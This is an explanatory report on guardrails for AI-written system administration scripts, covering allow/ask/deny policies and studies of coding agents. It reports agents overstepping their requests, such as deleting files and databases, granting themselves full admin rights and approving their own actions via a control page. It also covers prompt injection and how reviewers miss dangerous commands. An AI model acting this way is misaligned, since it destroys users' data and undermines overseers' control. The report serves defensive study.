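# Safety guardrails for AI-generated system administration scripts

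## How a plain-language request becomes a running script

System administration is the work of keeping computers usable, such as installing updates, freeing disk space, managing accounts, and repairing faults. Administrators do much of this work by typing commands or running scripts, and large language models can now write both from a request in ordinary words. Some tools give the result to a person, while others run it themselves. Either way, one wrong line can erase a disk or switch off a virus scanner, so the makers of these tools add guardrails, which are checks or limits between what the model proposes and what the computer does.

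### Commands, administrator rights and managed fleets

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and the shell is the program that reads it and carries it out. Linux machines mostly use Bash, while Windows administrators mostly use PowerShell, which Microsoft describes as a command-line shell combined with a scripting language and a configuration management framework. A script is a series of such commands. Many jobs need only a single line. In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu and Wang (2026) assembled 952 real automation tasks for Bash, of which 773 were single-line commands and 179 were longer scripts. A single line can still do a lot of damage, since one command can delete a folder and everything in it, and a deletion from the shell normally bypasses the recycle bin.

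What a command can do depends on the account that runs it. According to Microsoft's *Local accounts*, the built-in Administrator account in Windows has full control of the files, directories, services (programs that run in the background) and other resources on the machine. But Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* explains that administrators work with ordinary rights until they approve a task that needs more, such as changing a user's account type or restoring system backup files. That approval applies to a running program rather than a single command, so a script that starts with administrator rights keeps them until it ends.

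Organisations with many computers usually manage them together through a service such as Intune, rather than repairing them one at a time. Microsoft describes Intune as a cloud service for enrolling, configuring, securing and updating devices. Its *Use PowerShell Scripts on Windows Devices in Intune* explains how to run one script on many devices. An administrator uploads the script, chooses whether it runs with the signed-in user's rights or as the system itself, and assigns it to groups of users or devices. Software on each device then picks up the script, runs it and reports the result, and nobody needs to be signed in. If the script fails, the device tries again at its next three check-ins, so a script that breaks halfway through may run its opening lines four times. A mistake in the script can therefore reach every device in a group.

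### The stages from request to log

A request passes through six stages. The user writes what they want. The model generates a command or script. Automatic checks return one of three verdicts: allow (run it), ask (run it only after approval) or deny (never run it). If the verdict is "ask", a person or a second model approves or refuses the script. The computer then runs whatever was allowed or approved, with the permissions of the account the tool uses. Finally, the tool logs what ran, who approved it and what happened.

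Much of the difficulty arises at the first stage. Users rarely list the actions that are off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the model has to infer the limits from context.

Tools differ in how many of these stages they handle. A drafting tool stops once it has written the script. *AI Script Generator for IT Admins* (Hart, 2026), a guide from the device-management vendor Hexnode, treats the output as a first draft that an administrator reads, tries on one device and then on a small pilot group, and only then releases more widely. Hart gives no measurements of how well this process works. Language models have also begun to assist at the approval stage. Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* describes a preview feature of Intune that assesses the risk of a PowerShell script awaiting approval, while an administrator still makes the decision.

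An agent is a language model that proposes commands, receives their results and then proposes the next ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents of this type, which issue one shell command per step. For an agent, the checks, approval and execution therefore repeat with every command.

An administrator can read all of a drafted script before anything runs, but a single approval then releases every command in it. When an agent issues commands one at a time, a reviewer can approve or reject each one, but nobody can read the whole script in advance because later commands depend on what earlier ones return.

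*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in network and IT operations. It finds comparatively strong evidence for retrieving information and diagnosing faults, but considerably less complete evidence for systems that change configurations. It describes each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass. It also separates the authority to draft a change from the authority to apply it.

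For that reason, many of the available measurements come from coding agents, which run shell commands inside a software project. These commands resemble an administrator's, but mistakes are easier to undo because programmers usually keep a project under version control, which preserves earlier copies of its files. A laptop's settings, accounts and personal documents often have no such history, so the same errors may do more damage in system administration than an error rate from coding sessions suggests.

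### A worked example: the slow laptop

Suppose a user writes, "The disk on this Windows laptop is nearly full and it runs slowly. Fix it." The model proposes six steps. The target is whatever a script would change, in this case the laptop and its drives, data and accounts.

| Step | What the model proposes | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what takes up space on the disk | Reads only |
| 2 | List the running processes | Reads only |
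| 3 | Delete old temporary files | State-changing; destructive if it removes files that someone needs |
| 4 | Stop one process | State-changing |
| 5 | Turn off the virus scanner's real-time protection | State-changing and security-weakening |
| 6 | Format a second drive | State-changing and destructive |

A state-changing action leaves the target different from before. It is destructive if it removes data or function and is hard to undo, and security-weakening if it switches off or loosens a protection such as a virus scanner, firewall or log.

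A careful technician would begin with steps 1 and 2, and the support agent piloted on Windows machines in *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) has diagnostic tools for both. Steps 3 and 4 may be exactly right or quite wrong, depending on details missing from the request. For example, the process in step 4 could be a frozen browser or a backup in progress. Step 5 is awkward because virus scanners use processor time, so the laptop may well run faster without one and the user would think the repair had succeeded. Step 6 erases a drive the user never complained about and frees no space on the full one.

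### What can go wrong, and why

Two of the four recurring kinds of harm are data destruction and security weakening. Data destruction is the loss of files, databases or whole disks, as in step 6. *SNARE* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases in live use. Security weakening, as in step 5, leaves the machine working but exposed to attack.

New or widened access gives an account or program rights it did not have before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from the company's own use of its coding agent. The agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic reviewer caught the mismatch.

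The same Anthropic article describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units in which a computing cluster runs its programs). The reviewer also flagged this action before it ran.

Lists for coding agents usually add information leaks. In SABER, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues use, 104 of 682 test tasks fall into that category. A leak doesn't require any change to the target, so a read-only tool may still cause one.

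These harms have three main causes. The simplest is error, in which the model misjudges what a command does or what it will affect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a test of coding agents, found that agents asked to delete an irrelevant file sometimes failed to check which other files depended on it and removed the wrong one. The best-known figure for PowerShell comes from *Lightweight Yet Secure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that over 60% of the scripts written by GPT-4o and o3-mini without structured guidance were insecure. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The paper judged scripts with a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and some of its rules concern style more than danger. Human authors did little better, with about 47% of the public PowerShell scripts in the sample triggering at least one warning or error.

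Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats it as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can complete the task and still do things that nobody authorised. In its opening example, three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up destroyed an old settings file.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models by cutting real coding sessions partway through and having a second model play the user from there. One scenario tested whether the agent would make changes when the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions roughly twice as often as the next model. Across all scenarios, about seven in ten sessions scored 1 for overreach, the lowest score on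 a 10-point scale, and the averages lay between 1.38 and 1.53. Overreach was concentrated in a minority of sessions and depended more on the situation than on the model.

Overreach also appears to be more common than operating errors such as wrong paths and malformed commands. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, recorded it about three and a half times as often. Agents corrected about a fifth of the operating errors themselves, often because an error message exposed the problem at once, but an unwanted deletion that succeeds produces no such message.

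Prompt injection is text in a file, log or web page that the model wrongly treats as instructions. An agent that reads logs or support tickets during a repair also reads anything outsiders have written in them. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about this than about accidental damage. It is worth treating separately from accidents because an attacker chooses the command deliberately.

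*How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a fourth possibility, a model that pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic said when it published the article that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic's response is to block the action, whatever the cause. A guardrail that examines the action can work without knowing why the model proposed it.

### Measuring a guardrail

Two rates describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops.

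Suppose a support tool proposes 200 commands in a week, of which 10 are dangerous and 190 are harmless. A check that stops 9 of the dangerous commands has a detection rate of 90%. If it also stops 19 of the harmless ones, it has a false-positive rate of 10%, and about two in three of its 28 alarms are false. The proportion of false alarms rises as dangerous commands become rarer. If only one of the 200 commands were dangerous, the same rates would produce about 20 false alarms for each real one.

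Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through. It equals 100% minus the detection rate. In Anthropic's first published test of its automatic reviewer, the false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real cases of overreach, so the detection rate was 83%.

How often a guard blocks legitimate actions can depend on its settings. *Parallax* (2026), which presents a guard with several layers for AI agents, reports that the guard blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%) in its strictest configuration and none in its default one. With only 50 actions tested, a result of zero is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 6%.

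### Where a step can be stopped

The format command in step 6 passes several points on its way to the drive, and a guardrail can stand at each of them:

- The model's instructions can tell it never to propose formatting a drive.
- The tool can offer the model a fixed list of actions that does not include formatting.
- A program can read the text of the command and reject it before it runs.
- The account can lack the necessary rights, either because the tool is in read-only mode, which permits inspection but no changes, or because its owner follows least privilege and grants only the rights that the task needs.
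- Protections on the laptop itself can refuse the command, whoever sends it.
- A dry run, which reports the changes a script would make without making them, can reveal the loss in advance. So can a trial in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach.
- A person can refuse approval, as can an automatic reviewer, a separate language model that approves or blocks actions in a person's place.

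The log appears too late to save this drive, but an administrator who reads it can still stop the script before it reaches the next laptop.

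## Deciding which actions are allowed, forbidden or need approval

The policy is a set of rules that specify whether to allow an action, deny it or ask for approval. Every later check applies some version of the policy, so even a check that works perfectly will let a harmful action through if the policy allows it.

### Five criteria

Whether to allow an action, forbid it or require approval usually depends on five properties of the action, and the most obvious is whether anyone can undo it. A power setting can be changed back, but the contents of a formatted drive are lost unless someone kept a copy. Reversibility therefore depends partly on preparation, such as keeping recent backups.

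Scale matters too, meaning the number of machines, accounts or files that the action touches, which a service such as Intune can multiply.

The other three criteria concern security: whether the action weakens a protection, grants access or exposes a secret such as a password or private key. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, gives examples of all three. It is a taxonomy of risks for AI agents, with 185 variants grouped under 28 risks and 7 broad domains, and it sets a risky example of each variant beside a harmless one:

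| Concern | Risky example | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Stop the firewall | Check whether the firewall is running |
| Access | Open the Linux password file to every user | Correct the permissions on one's own project file |
| Secrets | Display a private key, supposedly for a backup | Ask how to generate a new key pair |
| Data loss | Format a disk partition | List the partitions |

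In the second row, both examples use the same Linux command, `chmod`, so a policy cannot sort actions by the command's name alone.

A taxonomy like this is a useful checklist but an incomplete policy. *SingGuard-NSFA* has only two labels, risky and benign, and none for actions that a person should approve. It classes deleting test records from a database table as benign, although the rows may be hard to recover, and does the same for installing a web server with administrator rights. Many organisations would want someone to confirm both. The taxonomy also leaves out risks that cannot be detected from a single message. Partly for that reason, it covers only 8 of the 17 threats in a guideline on AI agents from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

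### Where the criteria conflict

An action can do lasting harm even if it is easy to undo, so reversibility shouldn't be the only test. One command can turn a firewall back on, but it won't remove an attacker who got in while the firewall was off. Reading a private key leaves the file unchanged, but if the key ends up in a log or a chat history, the owner has to replace it.

Protective actions can also do damage. Isolating an infected computer from the network stops an attacker from moving on to other machines, but it also interrupts whatever work the computer was doing. Waiting for approval during an attack gives the intruder more time to act.

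The sharpest conflicts arise when the same command has different consequences on different machines. Stopping a process on a laptop may close a few unsaved browser tabs. On a production server, a machine that a business relies on for live work, it may make a payroll database unavailable to everyone who uses it, even though the command's wording, the account's rights and the immediate technical effect could all be identical.

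One way to settle such conflicts is to apply the strictest criterion, so that a single serious concern can move an action from allow to ask, or from ask to deny. This approach is cautious and easy to explain, but it causes more interruptions. The alternative is to weigh the concerns against each other in a score, which allows a large benefit to outweigh a serious harm.

### VIGIL: fixed rules on a support laptop

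VIGIL, Amazon's desktop support agent, is a working example of policy checks on commands. When an employee reports a problem, the agent collects evidence from the machine, searches Amazon's support articles and a store of solved cases, and writes a repair plan. Each state-changing command in the plan must pass rules in Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that compares a request with written rules and returns a decision. The checks run on the laptop, so they still work offline.

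Ahuja and colleagues give examples of each of the three verdicts. Their rules forbid formatting the system drive, creating a user account and deleting a firewall rule. Stopping the Chrome browser needs the user's consent because it may close unsaved work. Installing the file-compression program 7-Zip, a legitimate change that the user can reverse, also needs consent. Listing the running processes and displaying the system's configuration are allowed immediately. Each request for consent includes a plain-language explanation of the command's purpose and impact. After each step the agent checks the machine again, and if its condition has worsened, the agent changes the plan or hands over to a person.

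Which actions a policy should forbid depends on who uses the tool. The ban on new accounts suits an employee with a slow laptop, who has no need to create one, and a hidden account could give an intruder lasting access. Administrators routinely create accounts, so a tool built for them would probably place this action under "ask".

The firewall rule is short enough to read line by line:

| Line of the rule | What it does |
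|---|---|
| `deny[msg] {` | Opens a rule that refuses the command and returns a message |
| `lower_cmd := lower(input.command)` | Copies the proposed command in lower-case letters, so that capitals make no difference |
| `contains(lower_cmd, "netsh")` | Requires the name of a Windows tool for network settings |
| `contains(lower_cmd, "firewall")` | Requires the word "firewall" |
| `contains(lower_cmd, "delete")` | Requires the word "delete" |
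| `msg := "Blocked: Firewall rule deletion command detected"` | Sets the message that accompanies the refusal |

The rule refuses only commands that contain all three words, in any order. A command that uses the same tool to display the firewall's settings doesn't match, because it lacks the word "delete". Because the rule tests for words rather than effects, it would also refuse a harmless command that searched a manual for those three words, and it would miss harmful commands worded in ways its author did not foresee. Programs that parse a command's structure can do better.

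The rule also can't depend on the machine, the user or the time of day, because its only input is the command's text. The published examples don't show what happens to a command that matches no rule. This default matters because a language model can produce far more commands than anyone can list in advance. If unmatched commands are allowed by default, any gap in the rules could cause an accident, whereas asking for approval would only cause an interruption.

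### What the VIGIL pilot measured

Amazon tried VIGIL for 10 weeks on 100 Windows computers of the same model and recorded 153 sessions. To judge its speed, Ahuja and colleagues matched 60 sessions with similar cases that human support staff had solved earlier. The agent took a median of 11 internal cycles to reach a diagnosis, compared with 18 conversational turns in the human cases. The median diagnosis took 36.5 seconds, at least four times faster than the researchers' conservative estimate for the human staff. A language model estimated that users could have resolved 82% of the matched cases without a support engineer.

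Only 23 of the 100 participants answered the final survey. They gave the system 86.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with an industry average of 68, and 4.29 out of 5 for trust. People who liked the system may have been more willing to reply.

None of these figures measures how well the policy works. Ahuja and colleagues do not report how many commands the rules denied or how often users refused consent, and they give no detection rate or false-positive rate in the main results or the appendix. The trust score shows that respondents felt safe with the tool, but they could have felt safe even if the rules would have missed a dangerous command.

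In one pilot session, a user asked how to make a computer faster. The agent found the processor at 9% of capacity and no abnormal processes, and changed nothing. In another, it ran 11 commands, with the user's consent, to fix a laptop that froze after sleeping. In a third, it tried to restart the audio service but failed because it lacked administrator rights. Several users asked for the agent to have more rights so that it could finish tasks by itself, but a policy that allowed this would need stronger rules than the pilot tested.

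### Rules, labels and a model's judgement

An organisation can use fixed rules to decide which actions to allow, as Amazon did, but two other methods are also common. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

The prototype's developers labeled each type of action. Scrolling down a page is "never irreversible" and happens immediately. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user must approve it. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible" because it may open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. The guard can let an action run or hold it for the user, but it cannot deny one itself.

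The judging model receives the proposed action and the history of the session. Its instructions contain four questions:

- Could the action affect the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or an important part of the system's state?
- Could it have a significant effect on other users or outside parties?

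The user must approve the action if the answer to any question is "yes" or in doubt. The questions cover most of the five criteria above, although they mention the number of machines only indirectly and do not list granting access separately.

The instructions are also contradictory. One example requires approval when code creates files that the user hasn't approved, while another allows creating or opening files without approval. A model may therefore handle two similar requests differently, whereas a fixed rule with the same flaw would fail the same way every time.

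| | Fixed rule | Author's label | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Before use | When the developer builds the tool | When the agent proposes the action |
| Same input, same verdict | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Use of context | Only facts that the tool supplies | None | The session's history |
| Typical weakness | Cases that its author did not foresee | One label for harmless and harmful uses | Misjudgement, or text planted by an attacker |

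Labels work much better for a tool with narrow actions, such as "scroll" or "upload", than for shell commands. "Run a PowerShell command" covers everything from listing files to erasing a disk, so its only accurate label would be "maybe", and the judging model would have to decide nearly every case.

The evidence for the Magentic-UI guard is limited. Mozannar and colleagues tested the system in 24 adversarial scenarios, including direct requests for private keys, fake update notices and prompt injections, and none succeeded against the default settings. But those settings also included a sandbox and a separate browser without the user's passwords, so the result doesn't show how much the guard contributed. Even if the 24 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 12%. When the developers switched the protections off, prompt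 injections succeeded, and in one case the agent logged in to its own control page to approve its actions.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than necessary. Four wanted a check before payments. People disagreed less about the most dangerous actions than about moderately risky ones, which make up most administrative work.

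### Checking the order and approvals of a whole plan

All the policies so far judge one action at a time, but an otherwise acceptable action can be wrong if it's taken too early. Restoring a hacked computer from a clean copy is sensible, unless nobody has yet saved the evidence of how the attacker got in. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that covers sequences like this one. The setting is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. A language model drafts a response plan from a catalogue of five actions, and a program checks the draft before an analyst reads it.

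The program uses three types of rule. A mandatory rule adds a missing action, such as isolating a machine when the records show a particular kind of intrusion. An ordering rule adds a missing earlier step, such as collecting evidence before a restoration. An approval rule checks for proof that someone has authorised an action and, in the main version of the test, deletes the action if there is none.

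Suppose the model proposes a plan whose only step is to restore a machine. The ordering rule adds a step to collect evidence before the restoration. The approval rule then removes the restoration because it lacks authorisation. The analyst receives a plan with a single step, collecting evidence, and a record of both changes.

Barbieri and colleagues considered two alternatives to fixed rules. The first, putting the policy only in the model's instructions, would have left no repeatable audit trail, and its effect might have changed with the next version of the model. The second, using another model as a judge, could have given different verdicts from run to run.

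The test used 200 closed incidents from an anonymous organisation in the financial sector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two plans for every incident, one with the policy in the instructions and one without it, making 800 plans in total. The table shows the share of plans that broke at least one rule before the program corrected them.

| Model | Without the policy text | With the policy text |
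|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text slightly improved one model's plans and made the other's much worse. The study doesn't establish why, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will follow a policy it has been given.

The program changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). No incident in the set met the conditions for the mandatory or ordering rules, so only the approval rules applied, and the main result doesn't measure how often real plans put actions in the wrong order. A separate check with a larger set of candidate actions tested the mandatory and ordering rules.

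Two of the more impressive findings follow largely from the study's design. Violations fell to almost zero after correction, but the program that corrected the plans applied the same rules that defined a violation. The corrections also removed nothing that the human analysts had done in the same incidents, but the analysts' records contained no restorations, and the program removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models had proposed and the analysts hadn't carried out. The analysts' plans broke no rules, but the researchers inferred approval from the recorded task type rather than from approval logs.

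The most useful lesson for a policy's author may be that a rule requiring approval is incomplete until it specifies whether an unapproved action is removed or held for a decision. In the main test, the program removed actions that lacked approval, which amounts to "deny". Barbieri and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the program had held the same 466 actions for an analyst, which amounts to "ask". No useful action would have been lost, but analysts would have had to review more proposals that their colleagues had not found necessary.

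### Sorting the laptop repair

The criteria are enough to sort the six steps proposed for the slow laptop. The verdicts below assume the user is an ordinary employee and the employer owns the laptop.

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what takes up disk space | Allow | It changes nothing and reveals folder sizes rather than the contents of files |
| 2. List the running processes | Allow | It changes nothing, and VIGIL's policy treats it the same way |
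| 3. Delete old temporary files | Ask | Deletion may be permanent, and the user may have kept something in the folder |
| 4. Stop one process | Ask | It may close unsaved work, but the user can usually start the program again |
| 5. Turn off the virus scanner's real-time protection | Deny | It is easy to reverse, but an infection in the meantime may not be |
| 6. Format a second drive | Deny | It destroys data permanently, and the user asked for nothing of the kind |

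Step 3 could move to "allow" if the policy specified exact folders and a minimum file age, and the tool moved the files somewhere recoverable before deleting them. Asking the user works well here only if the request specifies what will be deleted. A user can answer "Delete 4 GB of installer files older than 90 days?" but has too little information to answer "Run cleanup script?"

Refusing step 5 is the refusal most likely to annoy people, but milder remedies exist. An administrator could reasonably exclude a particular folder from scanning or move a scheduled scan to the night. A policy can allow either with the security team's approval and still deny the blanket command to everyone else. The employee is a poor approver for this step because they can see how fast the laptop runs but not the added risk.

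VIGIL's published example for step 6 covers only the system drive, where formatting would erase Windows. Formatting the second drive needs the same verdict because it would erase the user's files, even though the laptop would still start.

### When the machine changes the verdict

The verdict for step 4 depends most on context. If the process is a frozen browser on the employee's own laptop, the employee knows what is open and can decide whether to stop it. If it is a backup in progress, the tool should wait, because stopping it could leave the laptop without a usable copy just before other steps delete files. On a production server, the person who typed the request may have no authority over the service, so the verdict should be "deny", or "ask" with the question sent to whoever runs the service.

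To make these distinctions, a policy needs facts that the command doesn't contain. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), for example, describes a system that adds information about the user, the machines involved and past activity to a security alert before ranking possible responses. In the paper's worked example, someone has stolen a finance employee's password and used it to approach a database server that the employee had never accessed. The organisation's records rate the server's importance at 9 out of 10.

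The system scores each response by its value in containing the attack, minus its cost to the business:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the employee's workstation has a containment value of 0.92 and a business impact of 0.15, so its score is 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498, and only watching events scores 0.105. The system therefore recommends isolating the workstation.

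Roy and Singh do not score isolating the database server, but their formula can be used to do so. If isolation contained the attack equally well and had a business impact of 0.9, it would score 0.374, below disabling the account, which seems right. Yet even with the maximum impact of 1, it would score 0.344, still well above watching and waiting. With these weights, a high containment value can outweigh any amount of disruption, so the score cannot serve as the policy by itself. The design therefore also sends plans above a separate business impact limit to an analyst, although Roy and Singh give no figure for that limit.

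The evidence for the system is thin. Roy and Singh used 5,000 login records, an artificial network of 50 machines and simplified estimates of business impact, and they ran responses only in dry-run mode. Their design also depends on accurate, up-to-date records. If the inventory still lists a production server as a test machine, a policy that relies on it will apply the more lenient verdict. It is therefore safer to treat a machine of unknown purpose as a production machine.

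## Safety rules written into the model's instructions

The easiest way to apply a policy is to write it into the model's instructions, which doesn't require anyone to write a program or change an account's rights. A tool's developer can put rules in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before every conversation. A team can add its own rules in an instruction file, which the agent loads when it starts work. For the slow laptop, the file might contain these rules: "Never turn off the virus scanner. Ask before deleting files. Don't stop a process that someone is using."

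Such files are common in software projects. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects that have one. Most of these files contain little about security. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 2,303 files that found security content in 14.8%.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training doesn't cover harmless requests, such as speeding up a laptop, but the model may still choose dangerous steps to carry them out.

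### Sentences and controls

A written rule influences which commands the model proposes, but it does not block them as an enforced control would. Claude Code has an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which the model interprets, and permission settings, which the program applies whatever the model proposes. A developer who writes "never run `npm publish`" in CLAUDE.md relies on the model to avoid that command, which releases a software package to the public. If the developer lists the command under "deny" in the settings, the program blocks it.

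Other rules are harder to move into the settings. Yan's example is a rule against putting customer secrets in logs, which requires judging what counts as a secret.

Sharma gives two reasons why a model may break a rule it was given. In a long session, the rule can get lost among everything else the model has read, and more immediate evidence, such as the habits in existing code, may conflict with it. The first problem probably affects an administrator's agent too if it reads thousands of log lines during a repair. Prompt injection can also override the instructions.

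The rule's author cannot easily notice any of this. A faulty program fails a test or prints an error, but Yan points out that an unenforced rule looks exactly like an enforced one.

### How many written rules have a matching control

Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and counted how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce without extra code. A program picked out 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model then classified 870 of them as security rules and compared each with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180.

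A control counted as a match only if it covered the same action, target, condition and approver, without also blocking many safe actions. By that standard, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). A looser reading by one practitioner gave 14.3%, and the language model's own count was 16.6%. These examples from the study show where the line fell:

| Written rule | Match? | Reason |
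|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A "deny" rule can block that exact command |
| Commit and push code only when asked | Yes | An "ask" rule can hold the command for approval |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No | No built-in control reads the content of the files |
| Run `npm publish` only for a release | No | The control cannot tell whether a release is under way |

The count shows only whether a control exists, not whether agents obeyed the rules or whether the teams had switched on the controls available to them. Yan also excluded hooks, small programs that a team can write to check an agent's actions, so hooks may have enforced some of the unmatched rules.

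The 4.4% figure would also be higher for an organisation that tolerates some overblocking. A company that rarely publishes packages could deny `npm publish` altogether and have a person run it on release days. This rule would fail Yan's test for a match, but it would prevent the accident.

In the language model's classification, 31.5% of the rules about destructive commands had a match, compared with 6.9% of those about authorisation and approval. A similar pattern would help administrators, since a ban on formatting drives is easier to enforce than a rule about who may approve a restart. The breakdown of matches by category is tentative because the model accepted many controls that the practitioners rejected and often categorised rules differently from the human reviewer.

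### How often agents exceed harmless requests

Where no control exists, safety depends on how well the agent keeps within the user's request. *Overeager Coding Agents* measured this with 500 harmless programming tasks, each containing something the agent could needlessly damage or expose. The researchers ran four products with six models, for about 7,500 runs, and a program then checked the commands and files for overreach. The table shows the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action, for the three models that all four products could use.

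| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The surrounding product affected overreach more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue. OpenHands still completed about as many tasks as the other products, although the study excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

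These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the program's flags were wrong, all in one type of scenario. The rates also don't describe everyday work, because every task contained a trap. The same caution applies to *SNARE*, which found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on scenarios built to provoke it. The evidence is also recent, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only one paper on the subject.

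The most useful result for anyone writing rules comes from a smaller set of 76 tasks. The researchers gave Claude Code each task twice, changing only whether the task included a block of text stating what the user had authorised.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

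*Overeager Coding Agents* treats this as a warning to test designers, because an agent that checks its actions against written limits isn't working out the limits for itself. The result is encouraging for administrators, who only need the agent to follow the limits they write. But the researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and other features across the larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

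### Vague requests and wrong targets

Coding tasks are only a rough guide to system administration. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Agents worked in an isolated copy of a working environment on tasks such as restarting a service, silencing an alert or deleting an expired file. The researchers wrote each request in 32 versions, 2,208 in total, and switched off all confirmation prompts.

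The versions differed in how clearly they described the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The next table gives the share of safe successes among the runs in which the agent acted. A safe success is a run in which the agent made only the intended change.

| What the researchers varied | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
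| How exactly the request identified the target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| How clearly it described the action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When a request mentioned only "the old one" and several objects matched, agents usually picked a plausible candidate and acted on it. They acted almost as often when the request referred to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it referred to a contained one (65.5%).

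Agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the product and model. Among the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, which overstates the problem.

The models refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs in any combination, so training to refuse gave little protection here. They asked the user questions more often, but the rate varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own product but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking questions explains the difference.

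These findings suggest that a rule should name exactly what it covers. "Be careful on production servers" conveys that mistakes are serious but doesn't identify those servers, as a list of their names would. This is an inference, because Ji and colleagues varied the user's requests rather than standing rules. It fits the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted a company's live database.

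The rates may not apply to current products, because both studies used models that are no longer the newest and neither had a person approving each command. Lim and Neo tested more recent models and found overreach in only a minority of sessions.

### "Use only the access you need"

An author who can't list every forbidden action may instead give the model a general rule, such as least privilege. The model then has to work out what the task requires. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model had to specify which files the agent could read, change or run. Programs then tested whether the task still worked with those permissions and whether an attack succeeded.

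Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that it didn't, including access to sensitive files. More reasoning time didn't solve the problem, since each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Splitting the job in two worked better. The model first worked through the task and listed everything it might need, then removed whatever it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

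A related study of 544 scenarios, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), examined which tools agents choose. Six of the 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Training can make a model less likely to use unnecessary authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) rewarded a model for using no more authority than its task required. According to *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a blog article about the work, the small, 4-billion-parameter model's rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. In an example of such training from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an untrained model gave an assistant agent a whole folder of documents and three tools for a legal question, while the trained version gave it one file and permission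 to read. The trained version also completed all five rounds of the task, one more than the untrained version. However, most administrators buy a finished model and can't retrain it.

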